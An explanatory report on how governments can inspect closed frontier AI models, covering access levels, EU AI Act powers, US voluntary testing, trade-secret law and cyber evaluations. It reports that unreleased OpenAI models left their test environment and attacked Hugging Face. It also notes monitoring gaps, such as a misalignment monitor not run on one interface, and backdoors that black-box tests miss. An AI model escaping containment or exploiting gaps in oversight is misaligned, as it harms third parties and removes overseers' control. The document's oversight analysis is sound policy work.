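# Government Oversight of Advanced AI Systems Whose Code and Weights Are Not Public

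## What is closed, to whom, and what oversight requires

A closed AI system is one whose maker publishes neither its source code nor its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that largely determine its behaviour. Public authorities oversee such a system by finding out what it can do and how its maker runs it, and by demanding changes where they see a danger.

GPT-6 Astra is a system of this kind. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released it on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long safety document, accompanied the release. A user of Astra sees little more than a box to type in. Behind the box are at least seven parts, some better hidden than others:

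- Weights. OpenAI encrypts its checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and has tightened access to them inside the company. Users never receive the weights, and outside evaluators normally don't either.
- Source code. These are the programs that train the model and the programs that serve it, meaning that they run it for customers. As a rule only the company's staff read them.
- Training data. The card gives the public one sentence on the material from which Astra learned: the datasets were diverse, and OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Contracted evaluators may learn more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort what a company can tell them into three levels. A list of excluded topics belongs to the lowest level, and controlled searches of the datasets to the highest.
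- System prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words. Users notice its effects. Charnock and colleagues put its text at the lowest level of disclosure to evaluators, who otherwise can't tell whether a model is unable to answer or has instructions not to.
- Tools. Astra can browse the web and run programs. Users watch the tools at work, while the design of the software that connects them to the model usually stays with the company.
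- Safety classifiers. These are smaller models that scan a conversation, and in Astra's case also patterns inside the network, and block harmful answers. A user sees only that the answer has stopped. Four private firms that tried to defeat Astra's safeguards for OpenAI could also see at which stage a block occurred.
- Logs. These record what users asked and what the model did. OpenAI runs automatic monitors over this traffic, and business customers can receive alerts. Because OpenAI has promised some customers to retain no data, it can't always explain afterwards why a monitor stopped a conversation.

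How much a government can see depends on what the law entitles it to see and what a company agrees to show it.

### Closed to the public, sometimes open to the state

A government can have access to an AI model that is not public, and can learn a good deal about it. In the United States, the testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since autumn 2026 CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies also supply versions with weaker guardrails for these tests, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings.

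However, their knowledge depends on the companies' consent. The evaluations are voluntary and CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* explains. Two months later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* added that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, and that in June the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments.

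Access also differs between countries. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's count, but it too lacks direct regulatory powers. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. If the reports are right, UK AISI lost its access simply because the companies withdrew it, despite having more resources than CAISI.

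### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms for an examiner's access from software testing and adds a fourth.

Black-box access is permission only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. For example, an examiner might ask the model five hundred times for help breaking into a bank and count the refusals.

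Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. The same examiner might see the probability the model gave each word of its reply, and notice that in many of the refusals the model had almost complied.

White-box access lets an examiner make full use of a model's weights, activations and gradients. Activations are the values that pass through the network while it works on an input, and gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output. With gradients, an examiner can calculate which odd string of characters most raises the chance of a forbidden answer, whereas a black-box examiner has to guess. Casper and colleagues distinguish white-box access from possession of the weights, since a company can let an examiner run any procedure on the weights and still prevent copying.

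Outside-the-box information is evidence about how the developer made the model and how people use it, such as code, training data, logs, internal test results and interviews with staff. An examiner who can search the training data can check whether it included the questions from a published test, which would make a high score on that test weak evidence of the model's ability.

Authors define these terms differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues allow it at the grey-box level if the examiner supplies only the data. Casper and colleagues treat source code as outside-the-box information, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes it in white-box access and notes that the training data is typically missing. A report that an examiner "had white-box access" is therefore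 hard to interpret unless it lists what that access included.

How much access an examiner needs depends on what they want to find out. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US telecommunications and information agency, notes that inputs and outputs may be enough to check for unlawful discrimination, for example. To estimate what a criminal could do with stolen weights, an examiner may need the same access the thief would have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum, because it yields evidence about the system itself rather than a description of it.

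### Why the source code reveals so little

Someone who reads the source code of a tax program can find the line that sets the rate. A neural network has no such line. Its output can be written as

y = f(x; θ)

where x is the input, θ stands for the weights and f for the structure of the network. The source code sets out f. It also sets out the training procedure, which in outline is to show the network a piece of data, measure the error, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. The values of θ come out of that procedure and depend on the data. They are not in the code, and neither is any statement about whether the model will help to write malware.

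Two models can run on identical code and behave in opposite ways if their weights differ. Something close to this happens when companies give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code alone, for the reason just given, but the point doesn't extend to weights, which determine what a neural network will do roughly as source code determines what a tax program will do.

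Lacking the code therefore handicaps a government less than it might seem, but it still matters, because the serving code would show which filters run, in what order, and which traffic bypasses them. For example, OpenAI discloses that it does not apply its monitor for misaligned behaviour to Astra on one of its programming interfaces, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. An overseer might prefer to confirm this in the code.

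Oversight is much harder for a government that lacks access to a model's weights, training data and logs. Without the weights, it has to rely on black-box tests, which are unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Without the training data, it can't easily tell whether the model worked out an answer or memorised it. Without the logs, it has to depend on the company's account of what happened after release.

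### Why developers keep their systems closed

The arguments for closure are that it protects trade secrets and helps prevent theft and misuse. Competitors could copy a company's methods for selecting and cleaning data, and even an outsider who sees only a model's word probabilities can work out its size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to the next. Theft of the weights is more serious because a thief could run the model without the classifiers and monitors around it. Details of the safeguards could help people get past them, which is OpenAI's stated reason for publishing only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report on Astra. NTIA also raises the privacy of people whose data an examiner would see.

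These are serious reasons, and critics of the companies accept many of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls many safety-relevant details "legitimately confidential". The critics object that the same confidentiality shields companies from scrutiny. Outsiders rarely learn under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Companies that let assessors in can still influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework".

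OpenAI's leadership drew on the full Safeguards Report when it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for launch, but the public cannot check that judgement against the report. OpenAI did show selected outside experts its biological threat scenarios, which it considers too dangerous to publish. This suggests that the argument for closure is much stronger against publication than against showing the same material to a vetted examiner under controlled conditions. Publishing the weights would give the model to everyone, including thieves and people who would misuse it. Every additional reader adds some risk, but Charnock and colleagues regard leaks by evaluators as unlikely and expect that safeguards from other industries can contain most of the danger.

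### Superhuman in a stated field

Oversight is harder when the system knows more than the people who examine it. "Superhuman" here means better than the best human experts at a named task or in a named field.

Mathematics offers the most striking evidence. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The people who set these problems know the answers, so the score alone can't show that Astra surpasses them. Open problems are a better test because no expert has an answer. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's August 2026 statement that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten open problems, including high-dimensional sphere packing, for about $2,000 of computation. An OpenAI researcher added that the company had tried other major problems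 without success.

In October OpenAI published 372 more results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, took an independent look at them:

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Results published | 372, or roughly 9% of the attempts |
| Full solutions, by OpenAI's claim | 63% of the 372 |
| Special cases only, by OpenAI's claim | 27% of the 372 |
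| Results with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs | 42% of the 372 |
| Proofs withdrawn within days | 3 |
| Proofs in need of repair | 14 |

A Lean certificate guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the collection. If even half of the claimed solutions stand, the model has answered more than a hundred questions that specialists had been unable to answer, though it also failed on about nine problems in ten. Mathematicians differ over how to describe this performance. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London rates the best models of August 2026 as at least equal to a solid, tireless PhD student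 in his area. In the same article, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers recalls two occasions when a model solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

Astra is OpenAI's first model at the level the company calls Critical in cyber operations. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one of OpenAI's trials, Astra broke into a widely used browser. It took 29 hours to attack a build that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model solved 34. But Astra solved none of the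 seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These figures compare Astra with its predecessor rather than with the best human attackers, so they are better evidence that it is very capable and improving fast than that it is superhuman.

Experts disagree about whether any system is superhuman in general, and the evidence is uneven even within one model. Astra scored 78% on a test of finding faults in OpenAI's own research experiments, which is below the company's threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. Brundage and colleagues report that many experts expect systems to exceed human performance across most tasks in the coming years. Because a model's abilities are uneven, an overseer's staff may be fully able to judge its work in one field but lack the expertise to judge it in another.

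### Models that are not on sale

The strongest system may not be one that customers can buy. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, whether or not the model is later released. OpenAI's staff used Astra as a coding agent before its launch. The company now requires alignment tests (checks that a model stays within its instructions) and a period of restricted use before it makes such a model widely available to employees.

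OpenAI said an unreleased internal model produced the 372 mathematical results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Headlines from early December 2026 on the *Math* page of AIAIAI.FYI, a news aggregator, state that Anthropic reportedly said unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Headlines are thin evidence for such a large claim, but if it is true, a model with no customers already matters to national security, and a legal duty that begins with a sale would not cover it. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover internal deployment because a model can cause harm without ever reaching the market.

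### The overseer's tasks

A government that wants to oversee a system like Astra, or its unreleased successor, has a sequence of tasks:

1. Obtain the legal power to inspect, or the developer's consent.
2. Test the model from the outside.
3. Inspect its internals and the records around it.
4. Confirm that the model it inspected is the one the company runs.
5. Judge the results, including those in fields where the model outperforms the examiners.
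6. Act on them, by investigating incidents and ordering changes.
7. Answer to the legislature, the courts and the public for what it did.

Each task raises two questions. The first is feasibility, or whether a government can do the task with the law, staff and techniques it has. The second is legitimacy, or whether the government has the right to exercise this power in this way, over a company and on behalf of people who will mostly never see the evidence. A government can meet one standard without meeting the other. For example, if CAISI examined a model very well in a classified setting but published nothing, citizens couldn't tell that examination from a careless one.

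## Obtaining the legal power to inspect

A state that wants to examine a closed system can ask the developer for access or order it to provide access under a law that punishes refusal. When the developer is willing, asking can achieve the same result as ordering. UK AISI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release without any legal power to insist. But a developer that dislikes the scope of a voluntary test, or expects an embarrassing result, can decline, and the developer with the most to hide has the most reason to do so. Compulsion has a drawback too, because a company facing a legal demand will probably let its lawyers read it narrowly, whereas a company that has volunteered may tell examiners things they would not have known to ask about.

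### Compulsory access in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, to compel inspection of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is in this class. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

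The Office starts by requesting documents. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the records a provider (the Act's word for a developer) must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission first used this power on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Article 92 extends to the model itself. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

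- The information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to establish whether the provider complies with the Act.
- The Office wants to investigate systemic risks at the level of the Union. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts is the typical trigger, but the Office can act without one.

The second ground is broad because it requires neither a suspicion that the company has broken a rule nor an earlier exchange of documents. For example, if a new model turned out to be unusually good at finding flaws in banking software, the Office could open an evaluation because of that ability alone, even if the developer had filed every report on time.

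The EU's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The European Commission may then request access to the model. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusal. The Commission does not need a judge's approval to make the request, although a developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts.

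Article 92 itself mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The detail arrived two years later, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Article 2 of that regulation lists the kinds of access that a decision may demand, and each kind would let an examiner do something different:

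| Access named in Article 2 | What an examiner could do with it, for example |
|---|---|
| Programming interface | Send questions and count dangerous answers |
| Internal access | Use a version of the model that only staff can reach |
| Source code | Check which filters run and which traffic bypasses them |
| Model weights | Retrain the model slightly, to see whether a refusal conceals an ability |
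| Hosting infrastructure | Look at the machines and software that serve the model to customers |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state during an interaction | Alter a value inside the network while it works and watch how the answer changes |

The list is open-ended, and access may extend to everything the provider's own employees have and beyond. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't technically comply by offering an interface too slow for thousands of tests. Together these powers amount to white-box access plus much of the outside-the-box information, but the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. For example, a check on whether a model discriminates between job applicants would hardly justify a demand for the weights.

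The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what its examiners do. A company that reads the examiners' questions could patch its model's answers to them before the evaluation ends, and some of the questions may themselves be sensitive. But logs also help a company detect theft, and an examiner working unrecorded on the weights of a frontier model is a sizable security risk. To address this, the regulation allows logging to be disabled only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. It does not specify who, other than the Commission, would keep a record of the visit.

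The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work on its behalf, but it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. This helps the Commission because the firms with the most experience testing these models tend to have gained it by working for the developers. One example is Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI. A developer may make a reasoned objection to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

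Article 92 of the EU AI Act appears to cover weights, since it grants access to the model, and a model without its weights is only an architecture. But the article mentions "source code" and not "weights", so a developer could argue that the Commission overstepped by adding weights in a regulation that was supposed to settle only the "detailed arrangements". The EU's courts have not yet ruled on this argument.

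### Voluntary access in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order creates a scheme for testing models before release, and every step depends on the developer's consent.

The scheme begins with a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order gives no threshold, but agencies had 60 days to work one out.

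Developers can then ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids, and can choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days therefore come before the first release to any other outsider, which may be well before a public launch.

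Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This only stops officials from using this part of the order as authority to require licences, though commentators sometimes treat it as a ban on licensing. Congress could still create a licensing power by statute, and powers under other laws are unaffected.

An earlier order shows that a president can go further without new legislation. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of very large models to report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. The order did not require developers to provide access to their models, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

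The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the present scheme: a major developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the danger. Another gap is that the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI's separate agreements with developers may fill that gap, but they are also voluntary. The government had finalised the framework by early August but had not disclosed its metrics, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026).

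Although participation is officially voluntary, the government has put considerable pressure on AI companies. Three weeks after the order, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), relying on a single unnamed source, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* recounts that in the same month the government imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreigners from using them. Anthropic regained permission only after weeks of negotiation. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* then relayed a CNBC report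 that the two companies' lists of partners would need the government's explicit approval. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not give approvals for releases and that participation is voluntary.

Both accounts may be accurate in their way. No statute obliges a developer to hand a model to CAISI or the NSA, but a government that can close a company's foreign markets overnight doesn't need one for the company to take its requests seriously. A statute would add stated grounds, a defined scope, a deadline, and a decision that the company could challenge in court.

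### State laws and the White House Accord

American states have passed laws where Congress has not. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the company to use any particular ones or give state officials a right to test the model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

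New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The act too relies mainly on published safety frameworks and on incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. These laws give a state government documents from developers, and an official who doubts those documents has to ask for more information or sue for it.

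Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president but not the law. It also gives public inspectors no right of entry.

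### Agreement in Britain, filing in China

Britain has no statute on frontier models. UK AISI tests them under voluntary agreements with the developers, typically before release, and has examined several of the most capable models in the world this way. Companies benefit because the testers are skilled and report faults before the public finds them. But the arrangement's legal foundation is weak, as became clear in September 2026.

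Chinese law gives the authorities the power to inspect generative AI services. Under Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company that offers the public a generative service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under Article 19, a company being inspected must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithm works, and must give inspectors the technical help they need. Officials must keep what they learn confidential. The Measures don't mention model weights, although "technical help" could include them. They also require services to uphold "core socialist values", so forbidden speech is a large part of what assessors look for, and a foreign reader can learn little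 from a passed assessment about whether the model could, for example, hack into a power station.

### Trade secrets and the right to compensation

Developers' main objection to compulsory access is that weights, code and training methods are trade secrets. In the United States, they can base this objection on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*.

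Monsanto made pesticides. To sell one it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on the product's safety, much of it expensive to produce. Congress changed the rules on that data twice, and Monsanto sued over the EPA's freedom to publish the data and to use it when considering competitors' applications. The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken it depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over, and the answer varied with the date:

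- Before October 1972 the law promised no confidentiality. Monsanto could not count on it, and there was no taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the law expressly promised to protect data that the company had marked as secret. Disclosing such data, or using it for a competitor's benefit, could be a taking.
- After September 1978 the law stated openly how the EPA might use and disclose the data. A company that submitted data anyway had accepted the terms in exchange for permission to sell.

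Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to claim money afterwards. It could not stop the programme.

The case leaves a legislature considerable freedom to require inspection. Monsanto objected mainly to others seeing or profiting from its data, and hardly at all to an official reading it. An examiner who studies weights on the company's own machines, tells no competitor and publishes only a finding about danger leaves most of the secret's value intact. The developer would have a stronger claim if the agency gave its training methods to a rival, or published enough for a rival to reconstruct them. Under the ruling on data submitted between 1972 and 1978, a firmer promise of secrecy also strengthens the company's claim if officials later decide that the public ought to know. A careful statute would therefore specify from the start which findings the government may publish. Executive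 Order 14409 promises developers confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property in general terms, but states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

A later case weakens the third part of the ruling. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a scheme that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government. The Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return, and it distinguished Monsanto's pesticides as dangerous goods. A developer would compare its model to the raisins, but a government could cite the browser that Astra broke into and compare the model to the pesticides. The evidence about cyber capabilities would make the government's argument stronger.

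An inspection law would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a business must normally have a chance to contest an inspection demand before a neutral decision-maker before it can be punished for refusing. This restricts surprise inspections much more than planned evaluations. A power modelled on Article 92, with written reasons and a deadline, could accommodate such a challenge fairly easily.

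European law addresses the secrecy problem by regulating how authorities handle the secrets they obtain. The EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive does not override rules that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities, and the AI Act binds officials and their experts to confidentiality. However, if the Commission has opened proceedings against a developer and finds an overriding interest in disclosing a secret from its file, the developer has a week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure in a reasoned decision.

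### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Several trade agreements restrict government demands for source code. The clause that matters most for American developers is Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020. Its first paragraph bars the three countries from requiring access to source code owned by a person of another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. As an exception, the second paragraph allows a regulator or court to require the owner to preserve the code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

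A Canadian law that required every developer, including OpenAI, to deposit its code with a ministry before selling a model would breach the first paragraph. If a Canadian regulator opened an inquiry into one OpenAI model, after an incident for example, it could demand the code under the second. It is less clear whether routine annual inspections are allowed. A developer would emphasise the word "specific", and a government would reply that the exception lists inspections and examinations alongside investigations, and that an annual inspection of a named model is specific enough. Governments would be safer following Article 92, under which each demand concerns a named model and states its purpose.

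Three further limits make the clause less of an obstacle to inspection. It protects only foreign owners, so it doesn't stop the United States from inspecting American companies. It doesn't bind the EU. And it covers source code and algorithms "expressed in that source code", which on a plain reading excludes the weights, although a developer could argue that weights are effectively an algorithm. The United States has also become less supportive of such clauses. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for one in talks at the World Trade Organization, to keep room for domestic regulation of technology.

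### Models that never reach a market

Most of these laws regulate products, and a model that a company keeps for itself may not count as one. This gap is more serious than the trade-secret problem because the strongest model may be unreleased.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. MLex (2026) asked the Commission whether the Act applied to those models. The Commission answered that internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, told MLex that this answer did not provide enough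 legal certainty.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the fullest argument that the Act covers internal use. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a developer that gives its staff in Dublin an unreleased coding agent has put the agent into service. Article 2(8) then exempts a system only until its first deployment, whether internal or external. A separate exception for systems built solely for scientific research would still apply.

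The first difficulty is geographical, since most of the staff who use unreleased models work in California. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, answers that the Act also applies where people in the Union use a system's output, so a model running in California would be covered once its work reached the Dublin office. The second and harder difficulty is that "putting into service" is a term for AI systems, meaning finished applications, whereas Articles 91 and 92 concern general-purpose models, and the Act reaches the makers of those when they place a model on the market. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. But the recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The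 exemption therefore depends largely on what counts as "essential". A model that sorts a developer's invoices is exempt, but one that writes most of the code for the developer's next commercial model probably is not, though a court might disagree.

The Commission also told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of advanced models must control systemic risks over a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. This makes sense for a model that eventually goes on sale, because once the Act applies, the developer's duties cover the earlier stages too, but nothing triggers those duties for a model that never goes on sale. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, has since claimed that the law is enforceable from the testing phase whenever a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express reports in *EU vows AI rules will protect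 Europeans. Will they?* that four members of the European Parliament reject this, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act.

The Commission's critics seem to have the better reading of the current text, at least for models that stay in the laboratory. The law is less clear about models that escape. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the attack on Hugging Face happened in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, told MLex that the Act could not be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that escapes. This is persuasive as a view of what the law should achieve, but it is a guess about how a court would rule.

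Outside California, the rules in other jurisdictions also fail to cover models used only inside a company. China's Measures exempt companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. The American scheme counts its 30 days back from a planned release to partners, so the period can't be set for a model with no planned release. Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The state can't inspect the models, but it gets summaries of those assessments, which will at least alert it to risks it could ask about.

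### Powers on paper and access in practice

The dispute over Claude Mythos shows that the legal power to inspect a model does not guarantee access to it. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. UK AISI tested the model despite having no legal powers. By May, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, while OpenAI had offered its new cyber model unprompted. Regnier avoided the question when asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos.

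In late May Anthropic proposed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use the model. Months of argument over the type and scope of access followed, interrupted by the American export restrictions. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026), but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September.

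The Commission could not enforce Article 92 until August, so the spring is better evidence of what happens to a regulator without compulsory powers than of any weakness in the article. The September outcome is more informative about Article 92 because the Commission had the power by then. Access still came through what Regnier called "constructive engagement", went to an agency other than the AI Office, and left out the newest version. The Commission may have preferred not to risk a new power on a model with few European users. It may also have feared the reaction in Washington.

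The AI Office has since become firmer about documents. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered papers on the summer's hacking incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and formal requests followed. If the replies are also insufficient, the first ground for an Article 92 evaluation will be met, provided the Act applies to the models involved.

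Export controls would make such an evaluation much harder. If the Commission had demanded the weights of Mythos 5 while the American restrictions were in force, Anthropic would have had to choose between a European fine and breaking American law. Because its headquarters, staff and computers are in the United States, it would almost certainly have obeyed American law. An unnamed EU official admitted that the access problem could arise again, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

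Britain has no statute to compel access, so its testing depends on developers' consent. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* and Kelly both relay a Politico report about further models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. According to that report, the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and "they're American companies". British testing may therefore need Washington's agreement as well as the developer's. The institute had tested Astra only weeks before, which suggests that Washington changed its policy, or at least applied it unevenly,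 more than that relations between the institute and the companies broke down.

The White House then relented, according to press reports relayed in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. He added in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Parliament could give the institute a statutory right to test any model on sale in Britain. This would help the institute if a company were reluctant, but it would help much less if the American government objected, because that government could forbid the company to comply.

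## Testing a model from the outside

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access to a model. As they define it, this access can still let evaluators read the model's written reasoning (the steps many models write before they answer), test saved versions from different points in training, and use a version without its safeguards.

### From a stated risk to a result

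An evaluation begins with a risk stated precisely enough to test. "Once connected to a company's network, the model could take it over without human help" is testable because it specifies a harm, a starting point and an amount of help, while "the model is good at hacking" is too vague. The starting point matters because a model that can take over a network from inside may be unable to get in from outside.

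The examiners then build tasks. UK AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task, the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Narrow tasks are quick to run and easy to mark, but each one tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry out such a chain, UK AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Ranges are slow to build. A later one, Zero Energy, took five months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity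 test in five hours*.

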